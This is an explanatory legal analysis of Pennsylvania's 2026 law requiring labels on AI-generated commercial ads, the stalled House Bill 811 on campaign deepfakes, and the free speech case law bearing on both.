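Greenspoon Marder warns that a company running the same ad in all three states can't rely on one state's label to satisfy the others. Pennsylvania's wording mentions AI but not a performer, while California accepts "no human performer is depicted", which doesn't mention AI. If the flask ad also misrepresented the flask, the company could use a longer label: "This ad features a synthetic performer and contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence." Those 17 words would take more than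 four seconds to read at the pace assumed for the jacket ad.

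## Why the law does not cover political ads

The Act, as quoted by Loeb & Loeb, requires a label only when an ad gives a false impression of "the goods or services being advertised". Candidates are not goods or services, and campaign ads are made to win votes rather than sell something, so an ordinary campaign ad falls outside the Act even if everything in it is fake.

A false "consumer" perception triggers the Act, and voters don't buy a governor's services. Treating campaign ads as ads for a candidate's services as a public official therefore stretches the wording too far. The official title refers to unfair methods of competition, not elections, and no published account of the Act describes a provision on candidates or campaigns. Even if a court accepted the broader reading, many attack ads could claim the exemption for commentary and criticism.

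Even before the 2026 amendment narrowed it, Senate Bill 806 would probably not have covered campaign ads, because the consumer protection law applies only to trade and commerce.

Legislators also dealt with political ads in separate bills. When the Senate Communications and Technology Committee approved Senate Bill 806 on 6 May 2026, it already had House Bill 811, the House's bill on campaign deepfakes. Fifteen days later, senators introduced another bill on AI in political ads. Pisciottano, the Act's lead sponsor, cosponsored it, which suggests he did not think the Act already covered political ads.

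### Merchandise, donations and ballot questions

A campaign can still be an advertiser when it sells things. Suppose a candidate's online store offers a $30 hat, and an AI-generated picture shows an embroidered logo when the real one is a cheap print. The picture misleads buyers about the hat, so the campaign must label it, as a clothing shop would. If the same page has an AI video of the candidate's opponent burning a flag, the video needs no label under the Act, because it misleads people about the opponent, not the hat.

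A campaign's appeal for donations, like a charity's, usually falls outside the Act, even if an AI-generated picture of a packed stadium misleads donors about the candidate's popularity. The answer is less clear when the campaign offers something in return, such as a $500 ticket to dinner with the candidate. If an AI-generated picture shows a famous singer at the dinner who isn't coming, it misleads buyers about what they are paying for. The campaign could argue that Pennsylvania's Election Code counts tickets to fundraising dinners as contributions. But a payment can be a contribution and also buy a meal, so an official would have a reasonable case that the Act applies.

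An ad about a ballot question is political even if a business pays for it. Some Pennsylvania towns ban alcohol sales and occasionally vote on whether to allow them. If a brewery urges a yes vote with an AI-generated scene of a thriving main street, the scene is a prediction about the town and the ad needs no label. But suppose the ad ends with an AI-generated picture of the brewery's beer being made in an old Pennsylvania barn, when it is made in an Ohio factory. The ad now promotes the beer as well as the vote, and it misleads viewers about where the beer is made. As with the burger in the dragon ad, it would make sense for a court to consider the beer separately.

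### The Garrity ad

In October 2026, the campaign of Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, released an attack ad with an AI-generated version of Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent. Around 21 October, CBS News asked in a headline whether such ads were allowed. State law did not prevent them, according to *Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads* (Roach, 2026), which the public radio station WPSU published a week before the election. The station called the figure of Shapiro a deepfake. No state statute required the ad to have an AI label.

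The two campaigns had already argued about AI in the fall of 2025, when Garrity's campaign posted an AI-generated image of Shapiro in front of the Hollywood sign, holding a sign that read "Newsom Shapiro 2028". According to Huangpu's *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks*, an article for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA, a Garrity spokesperson called the image a parody of Shapiro's alleged presidential ambitions and said it was clearly not a real photo. He said the campaign's policy was not to produce anything that would mislead viewers into thinking something fake was real. Shapiro's spokesperson said the image showed the Garrity campaign's "tenuous grasp on reality".

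WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) describes another image from that fall, which showed a cartoonish Shapiro beside a sign about the late state budget. One letter on the sign was nearly illegible. Few people would have mistaken the image for a photograph. A realistic deepfake is harder to reconcile with the Garrity campaign's stated policy, unless the ad made clear that the figure was fake.

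Shapiro signed the Act on 22 October, about a day after the CBS report and in the same week that an AI version of him appeared in an ad. He described the Act as covering any ad that uses AI, which, read literally, includes political ads. Around two days after its report on the Garrity ad, CBS News ran *Pennsylvania one of the first states to require disclosures on AI-generated ads*, a headline that doesn't mention goods or services. Someone who saw both headlines could easily have concluded that the state had just responded to the Garrity ad. These events could plausibly explain the confusion about the Act, but nobody seems to have studied the cause. Even if the Act had covered the ad, it would have come too late, because it takes effect on 21 December, almost seven weeks after the election.

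The Garrity ad was part of a national trend. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, counted $137 million of spending on 220 AI-generated ads through 11 October, mostly by Republicans (Political Wire, *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True*, 2026). That is an average of more than $600,000 per ad. Some of the ads featured defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card (Solender, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026).

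### What House Bill 811 would have done

House Bill 811 was the most developed attempt to regulate ads like Garrity's. Rep. Tarik Khan, a Philadelphia Democrat, sponsored it, and Rep. Jeremy Shaffer of Allegheny County was the lead Republican cosponsor. In June 2024 a House committee approved Khan's earlier House Bill 2353, which would have prohibited AI impersonations of candidates made without consent and with intent to unduly influence an election, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Khan bill prohibiting misuse of artificial intelligence in campaigns*.

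The new bill, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of a Candidate Prevention Act* (2025), was milder because it let campaigns use deepfakes if they labeled them. It applied to candidates, political parties and committees, companies, other organizations and foreign governments, and to anyone acting for them. It didn't apply to a private citizen who independently made a deepfake and posted it online.

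The bill defined a campaign ad as any public ad meant to influence opinion on legislative, administrative or electoral matters. That definition would have covered the brewery's ad on the alcohol vote, but the brewery would have been liable only if the ad contained a deepfake, evidently one of a candidate.

The bill defined a deepfake as media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it showed someone saying or doing something they had not said or done. Its production also had to depend substantially on "technical means" and not on a human impersonator. AI was only one such means, so an editor who faked a confession without it could also have been liable. The cartoonish Shapiro would not have counted because nobody would take it for the real governor.

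The definition is harder to apply when a fake performance uses a candidate's real words. In 2026, Texas Republicans made a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, reading his old social media posts aloud, Huangpu reported. In North Carolina in 2024, a Democratic donor's ads used an AI-generated voice of the Republican Mark Robinson to speak his real quotes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s House passed a bill to bar AI deepfakes in election campaigns*. The makers of such ads could argue that the candidate did "engage in the speech". But Talarico never read those posts to the camera, and a viewer who believed he had would be wrong about his conduct. This second reading fits the definition better, because the definition covers conduct as well as speech. It also makes sense in practice, because tone of voice can make an old remark sound much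 worse.

In White's *Pa. House unanimously passes bill to crack down on deepfakes*, Philip Hensley-Robin, director of the good-government group Common Cause Pennsylvania, said he thought the bill would have required a label on a 2025 ad in which the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer boxed an AI-generated Donald Trump. That seems doubtful, because a reasonable person would hardly believe that a congressman had fought the president in a boxing ring, however realistic the picture.

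### Timing, intent and exemptions

The bill applied only in the 90 days before an election, a period that would have begun on 5 August for the 2026 general election. A campaign could have run an unlabeled deepfake throughout July and then withdrawn it, and viewers would still have remembered it. Supporters admitted this weakness, and Khan called the bill a first step that legislators could expand later, White reported. Rep. Paul Takac, a Democrat on the House committee that handled the bill, supported it but told the Inquirer that the danger does not begin 90 days before an election or "end at midnight on election night". For example, a fake video of a candidate conceding could do damage while officials were still counting votes. Takac also wanted the bill to cover people with no direct connection to a campaign.

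To be liable, the sponsor of an ad had to distribute it knowingly and intentionally, and with willful or reckless disregard for the possibility of influencing an election. An earlier draft also required an intent to misrepresent the candidate's words, actions or beliefs, but the House committee removed that in June 2025. The change would have helped candidates who sued, because a campaign could no longer have avoided liability by convincing a court that it meant the deepfake as a joke. It remained unclear whether "knowingly" meant that the sponsor had to know the video was fake. A party committee that ran a supporter's video without knowing it was fake would surely have argued that it did.

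The exemptions mainly covered broadcasters, streaming services and newspapers that ran other people's ads; internet platforms and service providers; and developers of the technology behind a deepfake. Margaret Durkin of TechNet, which took no position on the bill, had asked legislators to limit liability to whoever creates and distributes a deepfake. A campaign could also avoid liability with the candidate's written consent.

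Satire and parody were exempt only if they relied on a human impersonator and not on technology, so a satirist who made a realistic AI version of Shapiro would have needed a label. The exemption was much narrower than the one in the 2026 Act. It would have weakened the defense Garrity's spokesperson offered for the Hollywood image, though that image might not have needed a defense if viewers could tell it was fake.

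### The label and the fines

To avoid liability under the bill, an ad had to state that it "contains deepfake content" and that someone had manipulated or generated it "to depict speech or conduct that did not occur". This label corrects the viewer's mistake far more directly than the commercial label does, because it states that the event never happened. If an ad was in a language other than English, the label had to be in that language, and for images and videos it had to be in English too.

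The bill's time requirements were much stricter. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, and a voice had to read it aloud at the beginning and the end. The full label has 23 words and takes about nine seconds to say at a normal pace, so two readings would use about 18 seconds of a 30-second ad. The bill allowed "substantially" the same wording, so a campaign could have shortened it a little, but many would have found it easier to drop the deepfake. The drafters may have intended that, or they may not have checked how long the label takes to read.

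Labeled ads also had to contain an embedded, tamper-evident record of who created and edited the deepfake and what technology they used. The bill didn't make clear what would happen to a campaign that added the label but not the record.

House Bill 811 would have left enforcement to misrepresented candidates, who could have sued for punitive damages and legal costs. A court could have ordered the sponsor to take the ad down while the case was pending. To discourage candidates from using lawsuits as a campaign tactic, the bill would have let courts dismiss frivolous suits and make the candidate pay the other side's legal fees. The 2026 Act leaves enforcement to officials, who may take months, and a candidate can't wait that long during a campaign.

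A court could also fine the sponsor for each day the ad ran. The maximum fine depended on the office the candidate in the deepfake was seeking, and it doubled for super PACs, which are political committees that raise money only for independent spending.

| Office | Maximum daily fine | Maximum for a super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal office | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| State office | $50,000 | $100,000 |
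| President, vice president or Congress | $250,000 | $500,000 |

These amounts applied separately to each ad with its own deepfake content, so the bill avoided most of the Act's uncertainty about how to count violations. If a campaign for governor had run one unlabeled deepfake of its opponent for the last 14 days before the election, the maximum fine would have been $700,000, compared with $3,000 for one violation of the Act. A large fine makes more sense for election ads because a rich campaign might gladly pay $3,000 to win, and a court can't easily undo the result.

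### How the bill stalled in the Senate

The House passed House Bill 811 unanimously on 30 June 2025. The state Republican Party praised it as "a smart step toward preserving election integrity". Khan, quoted by the Pennsylvania House Democrats, called it a strong first step against deceptive deepfakes in election ads. The bill then went to the Senate Communications and Technology Committee. Its chair, the Republican Tracy Pennycuick, didn't tell White whether she would advance it, saying only that both chambers needed to keep working on these issues.

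Before the May 2026 primary, Pennycuick told Huangpu she was "hopeful" that her committee could address AI misrepresentation of candidates, but she still didn't promise a vote. Joe Pittman, the Republican majority leader, didn't commit to a floor vote either. A caucus spokesperson said discussions about further AI protections were continuing. The bill lapsed when the session ended on 30 November 2026 because the Senate had not passed it.

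None of these statements explains the delay. Pennycuick didn't seem opposed to the idea. When similar bills were pending in both chambers, she had called it critical to "prevent such blatant election interference", according to Times News' *Pennsylvania bill targets artificial intelligence election deepfakes*. Her committee also had time to take up Senate Bill 806, which she cosponsored.

Free speech is one possible reason. The Keystone's *Creating deepfakes with malicious intent will soon be a crime in Pennsylvania* reports that a 2021 bill to ban deepfakes from the state's political ads met free-speech objections. Courts have since ruled on similar laws elsewhere. Party interest is another possible reason, since a Republican campaign later benefited from the lack of a rule, although every House Republican had supported the House bill, which stalled more than a year before the Garrity ad.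 Senators may have preferred to write their own bill. A federal obstacle disappeared in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill.

### Senate Bill 1332 and other proposals

On 17 March 2026, Senator Lindsey Williams (2026), an Allegheny County Democrat, announced that she would introduce a bill requiring political ads to disclose any use of AI in their creation. Senate Bill 1332, on notice of the use of AI in political ads, followed on 21 May and went to the Senate State Government Committee. It is probably the bill she announced, because the subject matches and FastDemocracy's *SB 1332* (2026) does not list her among the 11 cosponsors, which is consistent with her being the main sponsor. The bill has no recorded action after the referral, and it lapsed in November along with other unfinished bills.

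As announced, the proposal was much broader than House Bill 811 because it covered ads that used AI, whether or not they misrepresented anyone. Lindsay Krug, a Republican candidate for the state House in Adams County, used AI to generate a campaign photo of herself because she couldn't justify paying for a photo shoot, Huangpu reported. Williams's proposal would apparently have required Krug to disclose this in her ads, but House Bill 811 would not have, since she had obviously agreed to the picture.

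Williams's proposal, like Pielli's broad bill, had the advantage of leaving less to the advertiser's judgment. But her announcement mentions a 2025 survey in which a clear majority of political consultants and ad-makers said they use AI tools daily. If an ad needed a label whenever AI had helped with the script or editing, voters would see labels on most ads and might stop noticing them on deepfakes.

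Rather than wait for the state, members of the Allegheny County Council introduced legislation in September 2026 to require a disclaimer on AI-created campaign content, according to WPXI's *Allegheny County council members introducing legislation calling for disclaimer* (2026). A county rule would work poorly for a governor's race, because campaigns run the same ads in many counties. Courts might also find that state election law preempts it.

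### Laws that already apply to campaigns

The state law most relevant to campaign deepfakes is Act 35 of 2025, which Pennycuick sponsored and Shapiro signed that July. It made non-consensual digital impersonation a form of forgery, and The Keystone describes it as aimed at deepfakes made with malicious intent. The basic offense is a first-degree misdemeanor, punishable in Pennsylvania by up to five years in prison. With fraudulent intent, it becomes a third-degree felony, punishable by up to seven years. Pennycuick said the law protects parody, satire and other forms of free speech.

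A prosecutor could try to use Act 35 against a campaign. The strongest case would be a scam, such as a deepfake of a candidate asking for donations that go to a criminal's bank account. *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*, from the Pennsylvania governor's office, describes a similar purpose for the law, emphasizing fraud and exploitation. An attack ad is harder to prosecute. Its makers want to hurt the opponent, but a court might not treat lost votes as the kind of harm a forgery law is meant to prevent. The campaign would also claim the protection for parody or political speech, and a prosecutor, often an elected politician too, might hesitate to charge a candidate weeks before an election. Act 35 therefore doesn't replace House Bill 811, which would have given the candidate a quick civil remedy. Legislators evidently agreed, since they kept working on campaign deepfakes after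 passing Act 35.

Pennsylvania's Election Code requires ads that expressly support or oppose a candidate to identify who authorized or paid for them. This "paid for by" rule does not require ads to disclose whether the person on screen is real. A candidate can also sue for defamation, but public figures have to prove that the ad's maker knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, and such cases rarely end before the election.

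Federal rules cover little of what the state law leaves out. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided not to write a new rule on deepfakes because its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" already applies to AI. That ban covers candidates for federal office and their agents, so it doesn't apply to a race for governor. Even in a federal race, it mainly targets people who pretend to speak for an opponent's campaign, which the sponsor of an attack ad isn't doing if the ad names that sponsor.

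The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone. The ruling followed a call in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire residents not to vote. A jury acquitted the man behind the call of the most serious charges, but the telecom company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million, the Inquirer reported. No comparable rule requires a label on a television ad. Federal law also bars a station that sells time to a candidate from censoring the candidate's ad, so the station can't require the candidate to remove a deepfake.

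### How many states have such laws

In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Pennsylvania is among the 19 without one. Lower figures, such as the 26 in Williams's March announcement, are usually older or use different criteria.

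Of the 31 states, 28 require disclosure, so a campaign can generally keep running a fabricated ad if it adds a warning. Louisiana, for example, requires warnings on certain ads that falsely depict candidates and on campaign calls that imitate public figures' voices. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some election deepfakes even with a warning. House Bill 811 would have added Pennsylvania to the states that require disclosure.

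It is hard to tell how much these laws deter campaigns. In 2025, Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Inquirer that state laws were part of the reason vicious deepfake ads had not become common. Spending on AI ads in 2026 suggests that any deterrent effect was limited, though the Wesleyan figures cover all AI-generated ads, including ones that campaigns labeled and ones that deceived nobody. A better test could use the 2026 election to compare how often campaigns ran unlabeled deepfakes in states with and without a law.

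## Free speech limits on commercial and political labels

Courts let states require labels on commercial ads much more readily than on political ads. The First Amendment limits both, because a law that makes people add a message to their own ads compels them to speak. If Pennsylvania requires a shop to disclose that its picture of a jacket is AI-generated, a judge will mainly ask whether the label is accurate and reasonable. When states have regulated deepfakes of politicians, the judges who reached the free speech question have presumed the law invalid and made the state justify it.

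The Supreme Court has given several reasons for treating commercial speech differently. A seller can usually check the facts about its own product, and it gains too much from advertising to stop because of a modest rule. Buyers also need accurate information to spend their money well. In politics, the officials who write and enforce the rules may be candidates themselves, so judges are more suspicious of their motives.

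### The tests for commercial ads

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on ads that encouraged people to use more electricity. Under the Court's test, the First Amendment doesn't protect ads that are misleading or promote something illegal, so the state can ban them. To restrict any other ad, the state needs a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without restricting more speech than necessary.

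Courts often apply an easier test to required disclosures, which comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they offer if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that advertisers have little First Amendment interest in withholding such facts.

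*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that test. California had made licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services, not the centers' own, and because abortion is controversial. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no medical license. The Court found that this notice would fail even under *Zauderer*, because the state hadn't shown that the problem was real and because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement. But the Court said it wasn't questioning ordinary factual disclosures about commercial products.

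### Whether the Act passes *Zauderer*

The Act is easiest to defend on the narrow reading, which covers only ads that misrepresent the product. Pennsylvania could ban those ads, so it can presumably require a label instead. On the broad reading, the state also has to justify requiring labels on accurate pictures, such as the bakery's cake. Under Pennsylvania law, courts must presume that the legislature didn't intend to violate the constitution, which gives them another reason to prefer the narrow reading.

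*Zauderer* first requires the label to be factual. The Act's label states that AI modified or generated content in the ad, which the advertiser can usually check in its own files. An advertiser could object that the label can mislead even when it is true, since Altay and Gilardi found that people tend to assume AI did all the work. But the advertiser can add a sentence explaining what AI changed, and courts don't usually demand wording that nobody could misunderstand.

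The label is less clearly uncontroversial. Many people dislike AI pictures on principle, and experiments suggest that disclosing AI use makes people trust an advertiser less. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a rule that made some companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free". The court thought the phrase implied moral blame for wars in central Africa. On the narrow reading, Pennsylvania's law requires the label only on misleading ads, so an advertiser could also argue that using the label admits that the ad is misleading.

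The reply is that whether AI made a particular picture is a question of fact, even though people may argue about whether businesses should use AI. Unlike California's abortion notice, the label doesn't promote a service that the advertiser opposes. The same Washington court upheld country-of-origin labels on meat in 2014, although some shoppers use them to avoid foreign meat. The confession argument is also weak in practice, because many cautious advertisers will label pictures that mislead nobody.

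The state must also show that the label helps prevent deception. An advertiser could point out that the bakery's customers get the cake they expect, and that the jacket shop's customers still won't learn from the label that the jacket is vinyl. After *NIFLA*, Pennsylvania can't rely on a purely hypothetical problem, but it could cite the complaints from Philadelphia diners who couldn't tell whether restaurants' pictures were real. The *Zauderer* Court didn't require a survey, because it thought the lawyer's ad was obviously likely to mislead people.

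That reply works for pictures that exaggerate a product but only partly for accurate ones, where a court would have to accept that mistaking an AI image for a photograph is itself a harmful deception. Pennsylvania could argue instead that buyers deserve to know an image is AI-generated, much as the Washington court accepted reasons other than preventing deception for the meat labels. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether *Zauderer* covers labels required for such reasons.

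Advertisers' best argument against the label is that it is too burdensome, at least for small or short ads. In 1994 the Supreme Court rejected a Florida disclaimer for accountants that was too detailed to fit on a business card. In 2014 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, considered a New Jersey rule requiring lawyers who quoted a judge's praise in an ad to reproduce the judge's whole opinion. The court held that the rule was unduly burdensome because it effectively prevented lawyers from using the quotations. An AI label that takes up half of a phone banner could raise a similar problem.

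Twelve words are much shorter than a judicial opinion, though. A court could also excuse very small ads while leaving the rest of the law in force. On the narrow reading, an advertiser can also avoid the burden by correcting the ad.

A California case may show how judges treat required disclosures about commercial AI. The AI company xAI asked a district court to block a state law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and the court refused. California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the West, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The comparison to ad labels is loose, because California's disclosures don't take up space in ads.

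Advertisers could also rely on Pennsylvania's constitution. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects commercial speech more strongly than the First Amendment does when the state has a practical, less intrusive way to achieve its aim. That case was about when insurance adjusters could approach people after a fire, so it is unclear how much the ruling would help against a required label.

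### Whether the trigger is too vague

An advertiser could also argue that "false consumer perception" is too vague. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The bakery can't be sure whether its accurate picture needs a label, and two district attorneys could reasonably give it different answers. The senator who asked "false as compared to what" made much the same point before the Act passed.

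A March 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling supports this argument. The court found key terms, including "materially detrimental" and "well-being", unconstitutionally vague in a California law on children's online privacy and safety (Marmor, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*). That law regulates businesses, so courts also apply the vagueness rule outside criminal and political cases.

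But "false" is a more familiar standard than "well-being". For decades, courts have decided whether ads mislead reasonable consumers, and they generally tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation, partly because companies can get legal advice. The Act also punishes only knowing, reckless or willful conduct, which protects some advertisers who make honest mistakes. A court therefore seems more likely to respond to the objection by adopting the narrow reading than by striking down the Act.

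### The tests for political ads

Laws that single out political speech because of its subject or message usually face strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest as well.

States can't avoid this test by pointing out that a deepfake is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a local official in California who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices agreed that the law against such lies was unconstitutional, though only four applied the strictest test. The government can still punish fraud and defamation, which normally involve harm to someone. Supporters of deepfake laws can argue that a fake video is worse than a spoken lie because it also fabricates the evidence, but no court in the cases below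 accepted this as a reason to leave deepfakes unprotected.

The best precedent for political labels is *Citizens United* (2010). Eight of the nine justices upheld a rule that political ads identify their sponsor, in the same decision that let corporations spend freely on elections. The rule applied even to ten-second television ads, which had to show the sponsor statement for at least four seconds. The Court asked whether the disclosure was substantially related to an important government interest, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The rule passed because voters benefit from knowing who is speaking.

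Supporters of AI labels can argue that voters benefit as much from knowing that a video is fake as from knowing who sponsored it. Critics answer that a sponsor's name identifies the speaker, while an AI label comments on the message and may undermine it. Both points are reasonable, so the result may depend on how long the label is and whether it applies to jokes.

### Rulings on state deepfake laws

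A state can also ban deepfakes but exempt labeled ones. Such laws have done little better in court than plain bans.

California's AB 2839 covered deceptive election content that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked it, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024).

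Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. But the law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one, which made it biased against certain viewpoints. It also went beyond defamation by letting anyone who received the content sue, even if it had harmed nobody. Mendez suggested narrower options, such as covering only lies about when and where to vote, or allowing suits only by candidates who had suffered harm.

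AB 2839 allowed satire if it was labeled, so California argued that the law only required comedians to disclose and didn't ban their work. Mendez rejected the argument because a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". The required text was too large to fit on Kohls's videos, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

The same judge had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, earlier that month. It would have required large platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Platforms would have had 72 hours to act. Mendez based the decision on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk,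 X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The decision therefore leaves largely open whether a state can regulate the people who make deepfakes. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The institute lists briefs on AB 2655 from early 2026 but no decision.

Minnesota's law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person depicted and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks the law can lose the office. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a parody label.

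In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit refused to block the Minnesota law in *Kohls v. Ellison*, but it didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. The judges found that Franson, who had voted for the law, had waited more than 16 months to ask for an injunction. They also found that Kohls wasn't at risk under the law, because a video labeled as parody isn't realistic enough to count as a deepfake. The ban may therefore still permit clearly labeled parody, even though it has no explicit exception for labeled videos.

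A federal judge also excluded a statement by the state's expert because it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The appeals court later refused to rehear the case, which is on hold for possible coordination with a suit by Elon Musk's company X.

X had made free speech and Section 230 claims. In 2025 the trial court paused the free speech claims and let the Section 230 claim proceed, as Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. That December, the judge denied X an early win because X hadn't shown that the law could harm it, Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports. According to FindLaw, the judge thought X itself was unlikely to share deepfakes recklessly.

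Hawaii's law, Act 191, is closer to what Pennsylvania's House proposed. It prohibited realistic fakes of people in election ads unless they carried a disclaimer. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident, Dawn O'Brien, sued before anyone had enforced the law against them. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images such as one of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled".

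On 30 January 2026, the judge in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, permanently blocked the law. She applied strict scrutiny to the disclaimer as well as the ban, because Ninth Circuit precedent applies it to nearly all required noncommercial statements. She found that Hawaii had a compelling interest but hadn't shown that voter education, factual replies and existing laws would be less effective than the law. The state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people recognize deepfakes and objected mainly that it would cost more.

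The judge also found the law too broad and too vague. It covered anything made with "digital technology", even if someone sent it privately to one person. Speakers had to guess whether their posts risked changing votes, and officials judging the same risk could be biased. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) presents the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law. Hawaii's officials agreed to settle the case in May 2026, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs.

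The latest ruling, from Montana, is the most relevant to ordinary campaign ads because the plaintiffs were a political committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. Montana required disclosures on deepfake campaign material, according to Ambarian's *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (2026). The committee had mailed AI-altered pictures of legislators with pride flags and pronoun pins to criticize their votes. Another mailer showed a candidate getting ten-dollar bills from a gas pump, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026).

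On 16 September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's law on AI campaign ads probably violated the First Amendment because it discriminated by viewpoint and wasn't narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) notes that the law required disclaimers only on negative ads, so flattering fakes didn't need them. The order is preliminary and protects only a legislator and his committee, according to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. Other campaigns in Montana still have to follow the law.

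These rulings make political labels harder to defend, but none of them considered a short, neutral label on a campaign's realistic and serious deepfake of its opponent. The judges in California and Hawaii were thinking mainly about satirists, and Montana's rule applied only to criticism. Another California law, AB 2355, comes closer to this kind of label. It requires political committees to state that AI generated or substantially altered an ad, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, and none of these rulings struck it down.

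### How House Bill 811 would have fared

The rulings against state laws all come from courts in the Ninth Circuit, so they wouldn't bind a court in Pennsylvania. A judge there would still study them, especially the Hawaii decision, because House Bill 811 resembled Act 191. The table compares the two, using the bill's June 2025 text from the Pennsylvania General Assembly.

| | Hawaii's Act 191 | House Bill 811 |
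|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Almost anyone, with exceptions for broadcasters and some online services | Candidates, committees, companies and other organizations, and people acting for them |
| When it applied | From February of an election year to the general election | The 90 days before an election |
| State of mind | Reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Knowing distribution, and at least reckless about possibly influencing the election |
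| Who could sue | Officials, the person shown, affected candidates and voter groups | The misrepresented candidate |
| AI satire | Needed a label if realistic | Needed a label if realistic |
| Criminal penalties | Yes | No |

The bill's defenders could show that it was narrower in most of these respects. O'Brien could have posted her pictures of Governor Green without a label, because the bill didn't cover individuals acting on their own. Only candidates could sue, which was close to one of Mendez's suggestions. It also exempted platforms, so it avoided the Section 230 problem that ended AB 2655. Unlike Montana's law, it covered flattering deepfakes as well as hostile ones, unless the candidate had agreed to them in writing.

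They could add that voters can't easily spot a fake on their own, and that a factual reply may come too late if the video appears the night before an election. Every court that reached the question accepted that states have a compelling interest in protecting elections. Outside the Ninth Circuit, a judge might agree that the label resembles the sponsor statement in *Citizens United* and apply the easier test.

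Critics could answer that the bill shared several of Act 191's faults. It applied only to ads on public issues and elections, and it treated campaigns differently from broadcasters and newspapers. In practice it would have been used mostly against critical ads, because candidates rarely sue over ads that help them. The Hawaii judge made the same point about Act 191. Pennsylvania would also have had to show why defamation law and Act 35, the new forgery law, weren't enough.

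House Bill 811's satire exemption would have been hard to defend, because it covered human impersonators but not AI. The Eighth Circuit's decision suggests a partial answer, because the bill defined a deepfake in almost the same words as Minnesota's law. If the word "parody" on the screen makes a video too obviously fake to count as a deepfake, a comedy company could have used that word instead of the 23-word statement. The Hawaii judge was less confident that viewers recognize satire, because people have mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news.

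The required label, which had to be read aloud twice, was also much more burdensome than the sponsor statement in *Citizens United*. A few words would be enough to tell viewers that a video is fake, so a judge applying strict scrutiny would probably have asked why Pennsylvania required more.

Another weakness was that the bill let a judge order an ad's removal while the lawsuit was pending. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before anyone has proved it unlawful. The bill didn't require the judge to first find that the candidate was likely to win the lawsuit, though judges could have added that requirement themselves.

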